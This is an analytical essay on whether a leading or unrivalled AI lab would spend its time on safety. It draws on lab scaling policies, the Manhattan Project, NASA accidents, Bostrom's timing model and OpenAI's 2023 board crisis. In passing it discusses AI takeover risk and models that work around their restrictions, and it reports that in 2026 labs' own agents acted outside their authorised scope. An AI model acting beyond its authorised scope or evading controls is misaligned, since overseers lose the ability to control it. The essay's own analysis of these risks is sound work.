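| Plan | Political will | Time available | Safety work |
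|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive investment in safety during a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend its lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly makeshift handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support from the institution | Hardly any lead time; limited compute | Getting useful research out of the AI systems and preparing a handoff that is plausibly safe |

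Plan E is for a world in which hardly anyone is making a dedicated effort. The main task there is to create more political will. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E.

Only Plan C relies mainly on a company's own lead. The ten years in Plan A come from an agreement between countries, so they are more like the effect of a common rule than a lead. Under Plan D, the company may well be ahead, but its leadership won't use the lead for safety, so f in the formula is close to 1. Rivals that are no faster than the lab never catch up, but the lab gains almost no time. A lead can replace having no rival only if somebody can make the lab use it, which is premise 3 again.

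Plan C also aims for much less than the original argument, in which a single project could in principle wait until it understood how to align its systems. A company with a lead of two to nine months has to plan on handing over to AI systems that it only partly understands. It would be better off than a company with no lead, but its rivals would still set its deadline.

Greenblatt's percentages are personal estimates, and they don't show how much each extra month reduces risk, because the plans differ in much more than time. A world that can agree on Plan A would presumably also have stricter security, more careful developers and governments that respond to warnings. These account for some of the difference between 7 and 75 per cent, so a lab that acquired a ten-year lead in today's world shouldn't expect its risk to fall to 7 per cent. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into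 Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leadership of AI companies especially important.

### What labs promise to do with a lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains something close to a Plan C commitment, which applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The commitment doesn't specify a number of months, but by the arithmetic above, it provides at most L months of delay. It lapses when the lead runs out, even if the safety argument isn't ready.

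"Highly capable" is a demanding condition. In version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, it roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The second test measures progress in aggregate capabilities against the fastest extended progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic sounds close to this, especially since METR's researchers, according to WPXI, attribute much of the increase to help from AI, but METR's figure concerns well-specified tasks rather than aggregate capabilities.

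Under a second commitment, if every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures, Anthropic would delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, or against one whose precautions Anthropic can't assess, though race pressure is strongest there. In April, Anthropic added to the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside these commitments, but that leaves the decision open.

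Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter on paper, committing it to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what other labs did. Anthropic now argues that if one lab paused while others went ahead without strong precautions, the least careful labs would set the pace and the responsible lab would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The author concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if other labs did not, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. In the comments, a critic called the move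 from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and said that the old text had clearly been presented as unconditional.

Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to promise an indefinite pause, but a weaker reason not to promise a short one, because a lab that pauses for less time than its lead is still ahead when it resumes. The main difficulty is that Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a lead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that its models had reached a dangerous threshold, because that could trigger very costly precautions or even a pause. The new policy creates a similar incentive not to conclude that it has a significant lead.

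OpenAI's position is less specific about rivals. Pachocki says the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", a commitment that does not depend on being ahead. He also believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. But he gives no test for when withholding would be needed, and he expects measures beyond one company's restraint to be necessary. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs share safety standards that continued development has to meet.

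In his September essay, Amodei does not ask any lab to give up its lead. Of the three steps in his plan, Anthropic committed to only the first on its own, which is to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company so that they can verify its safety practices. The second and third steps limit the pace of development, and they require coordination between labs in democratic countries and then between governments. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would provide the time for alignment without sacrificing commercial advantage or the US lead. If every lab slows by the same proportion, the gaps in capability stay the same while everyone gains time, whereas a lab that slows alone loses some of its lead with each month of delay.

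### What they have done so far

In November Anthropic went further and unilaterally postponed the initial training of its next model from that month to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. Amodei called the delay substantial because US labs are so close together. If Anthropic were three months ahead and had stopped all its work, six weeks would have used up about half its lead.

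But the rest of its research continued. In Lifland's model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. That is like working at about 94 per cent of full pace for six weeks. A product can reach customers six weeks late while the research behind later models loses only a few days. The smaller figure is the relevant one for delaying dangerous capabilities, although it is modelled, not observed. The six weeks may also help make this particular model safer, which Lifland's figure doesn't measure.

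Anthropic's other experiment, which could slow it down more, is to wait 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones. Lifland expects that continuing this practice throughout the takeoff period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on every frontier lab, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the two milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty. If one lab with a three-month lead adopted the longer wait alone and lost that much time, it would lose most of its lead by the first milestone and be behind by the second.

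OpenAI has also paused. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at a "real competitive cost". Neither company justified its pause by claiming to be safely ahead, so a secure lead doesn't seem to be necessary for a short pause. Investors didn't punish Anthropic for its delay at first, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but one day's price is weak evidence of how investors would react if a rival overtook it.

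### Not knowing the size of the lead

A lab can only plan around a lead if it knows roughly how long the lead is. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario in its policy applies. A rival's public models show only what the rival could do when it trained them.

This uncertainty reduces how much of its lead a cautious lab can use. Suppose a lab thinks its lead is equally likely to be anything between two and ten months. The average is six, but if it stops for six months, it has a 50 per cent chance of being overtaken. To keep that chance to 10 per cent, it can stop for only 2.8 months. That leaves more than half of the average lead unused, and even more if the lead turns out to be ten months. A single project avoids this problem only if it is confident that it has no hidden rival.

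Better measurement would help. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity over time, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposes using it with other tests to set common capability thresholds. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki acknowledges perplexity is hard to compare across labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that OpenAI calculates its figures on internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Embedded evaluators might be more useful, because they can see unreleased models and how they are made. If evaluators worked at every frontier lab and could report even a rough ordering, a leader could use more of its lead. But the labs would also learn when they were nearly level, and that information made races more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

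### Winning a lead by racing

A lab usually gets ahead by developing faster than its rivals, and that may bring the danger forward for everyone. Suppose a lab races to a six-month lead, and its example and published results cause the whole field to reach dangerous capabilities four months earlier. If the lab then uses the entire lead for safety work, the net gain is two months. If the field had sped up by eight months, the result would be a net loss of two months, even though the lab kept its promise. The lead also helps only if the lab uses it for safety, and by then the field has already sped up.

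Nobody has measured how large the acceleration is. Amodei concedes the effect but thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy of leading by example. Mowshowitz replies that a lab can also set a good example from second place or from a tie for first. Amodei agrees that the example still works from behind, but thinks it is less powerful. People who worry about AI have long disagreed about this. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists successful but careful AI projects as one of four kinds of useful intervention, and notes that its readers often assume such projects do more harm than good.

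The objection is much stronger against trying to win a lead than against using one. A lab that is already ahead can't undo the acceleration it caused, so that acceleration is no reason not to slow down now. But the lab needs a point at which staying in front stops being the priority, and the reasons labs give for being in front don't include one. Pachocki recalls that around 2017 OpenAI sought far more compute than it had originally planned, because it thought this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. In 2026 he gives nearly the same reason for directing OpenAI's research towards AI that improves itself, though he doubts that the research community should greatly accelerate such work in the short term.

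## Pressures that remain when there is no rival

A lab with no rivals faces no race pressure, but it may still be in a hurry. Premise 2 is that it would spend the time it gained on safety. The race models can't show whether it would, because each modeller has to assume what a lone lab would want. Past projects give some idea of which assumptions are realistic.

A few reasons to hurry do need a real rival, such as the fear of losing customers to an earlier launch. Others can outlast the last competitor:

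| Reason to hurry | Needs a rival? | Case | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience for the benefits | No | About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might save some of them | Goals that give more weight to avoiding catastrophe |
| Investors' deadlines and debt | No | The satellite-phone company Iridium opened in 1998 with subscriber targets written into its loans | Funding with no repayment date |
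| Sunk costs | No | US officials feared an inquiry if $2 billion produced no atomic bomb | Funders who accept that the project may produce nothing |
| Careers and prestige | No | Scientists kept working on the bomb when Germany was no longer a competitor | Jobs and credit that don't depend on finishing |
| Political deadlines | No | NASA had to launch a part of the Space Station by 19 February 2004 | A budget that survives delays |
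| Mistaken belief in a rival | Only an imagined one | US analysts feared hundreds of Soviet missiles when there were four | Better information about other projects |

Debt is the easiest of these pressures to quantify. If a lab has borrowed $100 billion for data centres at 8 per cent, each month of delay costs it about $670 million in interest, even with no competitor. Iridium, the first worldwide network for handheld satellite phones, was about a year ahead of its nearest rival, Globalstar. But its lenders required it to sign up a set number of subscribers within five months of opening, and it opened while handsets were still scarce. It missed the targets and filed for bankruptcy in August 1999. A lab with a monopoly could charge customers more to help cover its interest, but only once it had a product to sell.

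### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of a project whose rival turned out not to exist. The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years, but then pressed the American government to act because he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In mid-1942, as the Americans moved from research to production, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that German bombs might fall in 1943. Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany and assumed that its physicists knew what he knew. They knew roughly as much, but at about the same time the German authorities decided that a bomb would take too much effort to prioritise during the war.

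Allied officials discovered this gradually:

- *1943.* The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says that British atomic scientists knew by the summer that Germany would not get a bomb. British intelligence had reached a similar conclusion by the end of the year, partly because it saw no sign of the industry that a bomb would need.
- *January 1944.* General Leslie Groves, the project's director, agreed that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but refused to treat this as final while any evidence pointed the other way.
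- *February to June 1944.* Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress in February that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense.
- *November 1944.* Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific search of captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time.

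It is less clear when Groves accepted this. His biographer Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), dates it to around the start of December 1944. Other evidence suggests that Groves did not accept it until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the remaining German materials and scientists. Most of the project's scientists knew less than he did. A veteran told Arjun Makhijani that the scientists did not know officials had discussed, and apparently rejected, Germany as a first target as early as May 1943.

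The Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany surrendered in May 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that it had never worked harder to speed things up than between the surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima in August. The most obvious reason was the war with Japan. Japan had no serious bomb programme, but people were dying every day, and many of those involved believed a bomb would end the war sooner. The project also had to justify its spending. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned President Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring relentless investigation and criticism. The first test also had a diplomatic deadline, the Potsdam conference with Stalin, and took place on 16 July, the day before the conference opened.

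Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, did leave. In an account published in 1985 and excerpted in *Rotblat Account*, he explained that he had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb, and that he lost his reason to stay when he learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project. He also recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Wellerstein finds this story plausible but almost too perfect. If it is accurate, a future rival, the Soviet Union, had already begun to replace Germany.

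Rotblat's departure was probably less simple than his account suggests. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that the British partly pushed him out. The British were in a dispute with Groves over French scientists who wanted to go home, and could simplify matters by removing everyone who wasn't British from their team. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality, and his wife was still in Poland. He warned that he had left personal matters out of his account and that they were not unimportant. Norris adds that Rotblat stayed for eight months after the dinner, so the news about Germany explains the timing better than Groves's remark does.

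His colleagues' behaviour matters more for premise 2, because many of them had also joined mainly out of fear of Germany. Rotblat said the most common reason they gave for staying was scientific curiosity: they wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. He thought that most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

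In July 1945, Szilárd and about 70 other scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender, but Truman apparently never saw the petition.

The Manhattan Project met two of the three conditions for a single project. It had enormous resources, and Groves had about as much control as anyone could hope for. In its last months, no competitor was close to a bomb. It still hurried, because the people in charge wanted the bomb for a purpose that delay would have defeated. Frontier labs are not fighting a world war, so we shouldn't expect them to be as impatient as Los Alamos was.

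### Rivals who weren't there

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, compared his own experience in the late 1950s to Szilárd's. He was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. According to secret estimates, the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg and his colleagues worked up to 70 hours a week on ways to deter such an attack. He and another young analyst didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect from it. In 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, while the United States had about forty. Ellsberg concluded that years of conscientious work on an illusory threat had made the world less safe.

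Mistakes about a rival explain only part of these two races, and without them the weapons might not have come much later. In 1939 the fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered fission and Germany had excellent physicists. The letter that Szilárd helped write for Einstein to sign that year did not set off a crash programme by itself; Roosevelt approved a large effort only in October 1941. The United States had made its first intercontinental missile a top priority in 1955, two years before the alarm about a missile gap, so the alarm can explain some of the programme's speed and size but not why it existed.

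The Soviet Union was also a real rival, even though Americans had badly overestimated its missile force. A lone AI project could similarly overestimate a foreign lab that is years behind, and correcting the error may not slow the project down. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it learned that it was ahead. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed that the United States had secretly kept its own programme, which President Nixon had closed down.

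The practical difficulty for a single project is deciding how much evidence is enough to rule out a hidden rival. Groves wanted every suspicious report explained before he would disregard the possibility of a German bomb. A controller who applied that standard to hidden AI projects would probably never stop hurrying, since nobody can prove that none exist. Someone who accepted a small chance of being wrong could slow down much sooner.

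### Deadlines inside NASA

NASA's space shuttle programme is a closer match for a publicly funded AI project. No other American organisation flew astronauts at the time, yet NASA lost two shuttles, each with a crew of seven, after years of flying with faults it knew about.

*Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, reported later that year that damage to the joint's rubber seals had first appeared in 1981. In 1985 NASA made the fault a formal launch constraint, which should have grounded the shuttle until engineers had dealt with it, but then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The night before the accident, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature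 of the coldest previous flight. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, in the commission's view to accommodate a major customer.

The commission traced much of the pressure to the flight schedule. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and planned 24 a year by 1990, although it was already short of spare parts and time to train crews. The United States had made the shuttle its principal launch vehicle, so scientific, commercial and military satellites all waited for the same few spacecraft. The lack of a domestic alternative therefore added to the pressure on NASA. A single AI project might have the same problem if hospitals, companies and the armed forces all depended on its next model and had no other supplier.

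Rivalry contributed too. Europe's Ariane rocket competed for commercial satellites, and the Cold War made spaceflight a matter of national prestige. But the commission found that NASA officials decided without outside intervention to launch *Challenger*, and they were mainly trying to keep up with their own timetable.

*Columbia* is a better test, because the Cold War was over by then and Russia was a partner in the International Space Station. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle broke up while returning to Earth, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August that foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures, although the design rules did not allow for such debris. Each safe landing made the foam look more like a maintenance problem than a danger. After a large piece came off in October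 2002, managers let two more missions launch, the second of which was *Columbia*'s, before the investigation into that incident was due to finish.

The deadline was political. The White House and Congress had lost patience with the cost of the Space Station and had in effect put NASA on probation. To prove itself, the agency had to finish the American core of the station by launching the Node 2 module on 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. NASA's budget had also lost 13 per cent of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002. The board linked this to the end of the Cold War. Competition with the Soviet Union had been the main political reason to pay for human spaceflight, and nothing equally strong replaced it. In this case, losing a rival left NASA with less money and more vulnerable to deadlines.

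We can't tell from either inquiry how common this is, because commissions don't investigate successful launches. We also can't tell how much faster NASA would have flown with a close competitor. But both inquiries show that schedule pressure can be lethal even without a close competitor. NASA also lacked secure funding and the power to set its own deadlines, and a defender of the single project would want to give that project both.

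### The moral case for speed

A controller with patient funders, no political deadline and good information about rivals could still have an ethical reason to hurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A successful launch might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, but a failed one would kill everyone. Postponing the launch gives researchers time to make it safer, but people go on dying in the meantime.

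Bostrom first considers a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to about 1,400 years by giving them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. Under these assumptions, launching increases expected lifespan as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

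In a second model, the controller chooses when to launch. People die at a rate m₀ (2.5 per cent a year) before a launch and m₁ (0.07 per cent) after a successful one, and safety research reduces the probability of disaster at a continuous rate r. Expected lifespan is greatest if the launch takes place when that probability has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and P is 19 per cent. While the risk is above P, another year of research saves more expected life than is lost to that year's deaths; below P, it saves less. Unless the starting risk is already below P, it affects how long the controller waits but not the risk the controller finally accepts.

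| Risk removed each year | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Risk at which waiting stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

A controller with these goals has no rival to race and may wait a decade, but it would still launch at a risk that most people who worry about AI would consider appalling. If safety research is slow, it accepts even more risk, because waiting does little to make the launch safer. Bostrom adds discounting, a better quality of life after launch and some aversion to risk, but in the middle case these shorten the wait only from 9.4 years to 8.4.

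His more elaborate models are less favourable to a slow approach. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 per cent. If the controller can't change the arrival date, it should pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists. If it could bring the date forward as much as it liked, it should build AGI immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. A lone controller that followed this advice would develop capabilities faster than it otherwise would and pause only once AGI existed.

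The answer also depends on whose lives the controller counts. By the same formula, with risk starting at 50 per cent and falling by 10 per cent a year, a controller who expected to live 15 more years and cared only about those years would launch after 2.5 years, at a risk of 38 per cent. One with 60 years left would wait almost 13 years and launch at a risk of 13 per cent. Binder (2021) also noted, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take greater risks than would be rational for humanity.

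Several objections would lengthen the wait. One is that a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year gives the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of the world's population. Using that rate in the formula lengthens the wait in the middle case from 9.4 years to about 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 to 6 per cent. This overcorrects, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but the original figure clearly overstates the harm of waiting.

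A deeper objection is that the model counts only people who already exist. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that this leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to risk everything for tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this perspective all things considered, and was working out the implications of one part of a more complicated ethical view. In 2003 he had shown that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

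But counting future people doesn't always favour delay. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a safe superintelligence could reduce other threats, such as engineered pandemics, so postponing it leaves humanity exposed to them for longer. Delay lowers the total risk only if the danger from AI is large compared with the danger from those other threats.

Bostrom cautions that his results don't imply any particular policy, partly because nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives. A single project would come much closer to having that control, so its controller would have more of a real choice about when to launch than a lab in a race does. He also mentions the opposite danger, that a single dominant actor might keep finding reasons to wait another year and never launch, which competition would probably prevent.

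### What premise 2 still needs

Premise 2 is false as a general claim about labs without rivals. Los Alamos kept hurrying after the German threat had gone, and NASA's managers put their own timetable ahead of dealing with known faults. A weaker version of the premise is still true, which is that a lab that wants to be careful can take more care when it has no rivals.

We can't tell from the weaker version how much extra care to expect. None of these cases shows how much haste a rival would have added, and the rival's disappearance can also change the other pressures. It might make investors more patient, or persuade a government that the project no longer deserves its budget. To predict whether a particular single project would spend its time on safety, we would need to know who pays for it, when they expect results, whose interests its controller takes into account, and what evidence would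 convince the controller that nobody else is close.

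## What full control of a lab consists of

A controller who wants a careful project still has to get the lab to work carefully. Premise 3 assumes the controller can do this. The Manhattan Project doesn't help test that assumption, because General Groves never tried to slow the project down.

An order to slow down only works if many people and organisations go along with it. A controller depends on at least seven things, and can lose any one of them while keeping the rest:

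| Part of control | What the controller needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The right to choose and overrule the people who run the lab | A court or government countermands an order |
| Money | Funds that last as long as the delay | Lenders demand repayment in the middle of a pause |
| Compute | Chips that nobody else can withdraw | A cloud provider gives the chips to another lab |
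| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and know-how | Models and methods that stay inside the lab | A thief copies the model, or an engineer takes the method to a rival |
| Staff | People who follow orders and don't leave | Researchers resign, or carry on with forbidden work under another name |
| Truthful information | Accurate reports of what the lab is doing | Managers hide a failed safety test |
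| The lab's AI systems | Models that do what the lab intends and stop when told | A model works around its restrictions |

Different decisions depend on different parts of control. A two-week launch delay has little downside, but the controller won't order one unless somebody reports that the model misbehaved. A two-year halt also requires patient lenders and engineers who will stay. Control over the AI agents themselves can fail even in an obedient company, as it did in 2026 when labs' own agents acted outside their authorised scope.

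### Yudkowsky's six requirements

In 2017 an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good AGI project would need. His answer, published as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), lists six requirements and describes several grades of performance on each. He thought no project at the time was close to meeting them all.

- *Trustworthy command.* The people with legal and practical power over the project must understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is, because otherwise they may undo the safety measures. One of his examples was Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who in 2015 apparently wanted to release the code of superhuman AI to everyone. An adequate board would let the technical leaders prepare to erase the disks in case the board itself tried to do this.
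- *Research closure.* The project must be able to keep its discoveries within a trusted group. Yudkowsky guessed that outsiders who learned the key ideas could build an unsafe version sooner, with a tenth of the labour.
- *Operational security.* Even a major government should not be able to steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort. He expected a period of at least a year when the project's AGI would not yet be safe enough to help prevent others from building dangerous AI. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards and cause a catastrophe.
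- *Commitment to the common good.* The leaders and staff must credibly want good outcomes for everyone, both now and in the long run. Yudkowsky thought early AGI would need such close supervision that whoever ran the first system would hold a veto over every major use of the technology. A bad decision by them could be permanent.
- *Alignment mindset.* Everyone must expect alignment to be extremely hard, and somebody with real technical authority must be able to invent new safety methods. Some of the project's ideas will be wrong, and this person has to notice before there is an accident. He doubted that written instructions could do the same job.
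- *Resources.* The project needs enough compute, talent and unpublished ideas for a lead of at least a year over less careful projects, and preferably two. Making a system easier to understand and align often makes it less capable, so a project without a lead can't afford to do it.

Three of the six requirements (closure, security and resources) are about control of know-how, weights, money and compute. The common-good requirement is about motive, and the alignment mindset is mostly about competence. Trustworthy command is partly about control and partly about competence, because it depends on who has the power and whether they understand the danger. A controller could therefore satisfy premise 3 completely and still fail two or three of the requirements.

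Yudkowsky considered the mindset the hardest to get, partly because leaders who lack it can't tell who has it. He thought it essentially had to come from himself, his colleague Nate Soares, or possibly the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Even if that shortlist is wrong, a controller who can't tell good safety advice from bad may use full control to enforce the bad advice.

The requirements can also conflict. Yudkowsky's top grade for security is military-grade protection, but he found it hard to see how a project could get this without answering to a government he wouldn't trust to command it. A single project formed by merging several labs would also start out roughly as secure as the least secure of them. If a lab that screens all its staff merges with one that relies on confidentiality agreements, the new lab has unscreened staff. It could screen them and dismiss those who fail,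 but they would take what they know with them.

The list even includes a single global project that spends ten or more extra years on alignment. He rated it "unrealistic" and advised against trying to create it. He expected any attempt to produce another dangerous competitor, probably under commanders who would misuse an AGI if it obeyed them.

His reasons depend on how he expects AGI to arrive. If several labs reach the same stage at the same time and no system gives its owner a veto, the motives of any one lab's leaders matter less. Security also matters less if a stolen model is only slightly better than what the thief already had.

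### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board governed the company and had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but it lacked the other parts of control. On Friday 17 November 2023 it dismissed him, alleging that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and his co-founder Greg Brockman quit in response. Late on Sunday, Microsoft, which had pledged to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, announced that the two men would lead a new AI research team there (Fortune, 2023). On Monday, 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave. On Tuesday, the company agreed to take Altman back, and only one member of the old board kept his seat.

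OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

Most obviously, the board did not control the staff. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time of Altman's dismissal, testified in 2026 that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. The board also lost its own majority. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman. He helped to organise the dismissal but later regretted it and voted to bring Altman back, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever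 says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

The employees' threat was credible because Microsoft could replace most of what they would leave behind. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from starting a new company or joining a competitor, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ them and many of their colleagues. Microsoft also had the compute. According to GeekWire, Nadella said Microsoft couldn't afford separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce capacity from its own AI teams, and he had wanted access to the resulting intellectual property in return. Even if the board kept control of OpenAI, employees could take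 much of its know-how to an employer with plenty of money and chips.

The board had lacked truthful information for longer. Director Helen Toner testified that she learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board not being well informed. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), fellow director Tasha McCauley said that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Both women left the board when Altman returned, so they weren't neutral witnesses. But if the board heard about ChatGPT only after the launch, it could not have delayed the launch, whatever its legal powers.

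This was a dispute about a person, so we can't infer from it how staff would respond to an order to pause. WilmerHale found that the board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The same employees might have accepted a pause that Altman ordered himself.

The board also prepared badly. It gave important stakeholders no warning, held no full inquiry and did not expect to destabilise the company. Murati, who wanted Altman back, complained that people couldn't trust the process. Better preparation might have kept more staff on the board's side. But if employees follow a controller's orders only when they find them convincing, the controller has less power than premise 3 seems to imply.

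The board would also have been helped if the lab had had no rivals. Employees can credibly threaten to leave if they can do similar work elsewhere, with similar pay and compute. If there were only one project, leaving would mean giving up the work altogether. The first condition for a single project therefore makes full control easier to achieve. It also removes a safeguard, because a mass resignation can restrain a reckless controller as well as a cautious one.

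### Who can stop Anthropic and OpenAI now

Anthropic and OpenAI now both have formal structures meant to protect their missions from commercial pressure. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI has the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which has controlled the commercial company since a restructuring in October 2025. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the powers of each, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains Anthropic's classes of shares.

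| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the Trust or Foundation can appoint and remove | Four of seven | All |
| Who elects the other directors | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders | No others to elect |
| Economic stake of the Trust or Foundation | None | 26% |
| Who decides whether to release a model | Unclear from the prospectus | The chief executive or a delegate |
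| Special power to halt a release | None described | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |

Anthropic's investors can't quickly replace a cautious chief executive, because the public's shares carry at most 49.9 per cent of the vote, however many they buy. The founders' 50.1 per cent comes from a single share, which they keep even if they give away most of their other stock. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, that share follows the split among public shareholders. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days, whereas the Trust's own share never expires.

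The Trust can restrain the founders in turn. Its four directors are a majority of the board, so together they could presumably dismiss the chief executive. But if one of them sided with the other three directors, the Trust would lose its majority. The founders also helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

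So nobody at Anthropic has full control, and the two special shares guard against different failures. The founders' share helps a careful chief executive slow the company down if shareholders are impatient, while the Trust's share helps if the chief executive is careless.

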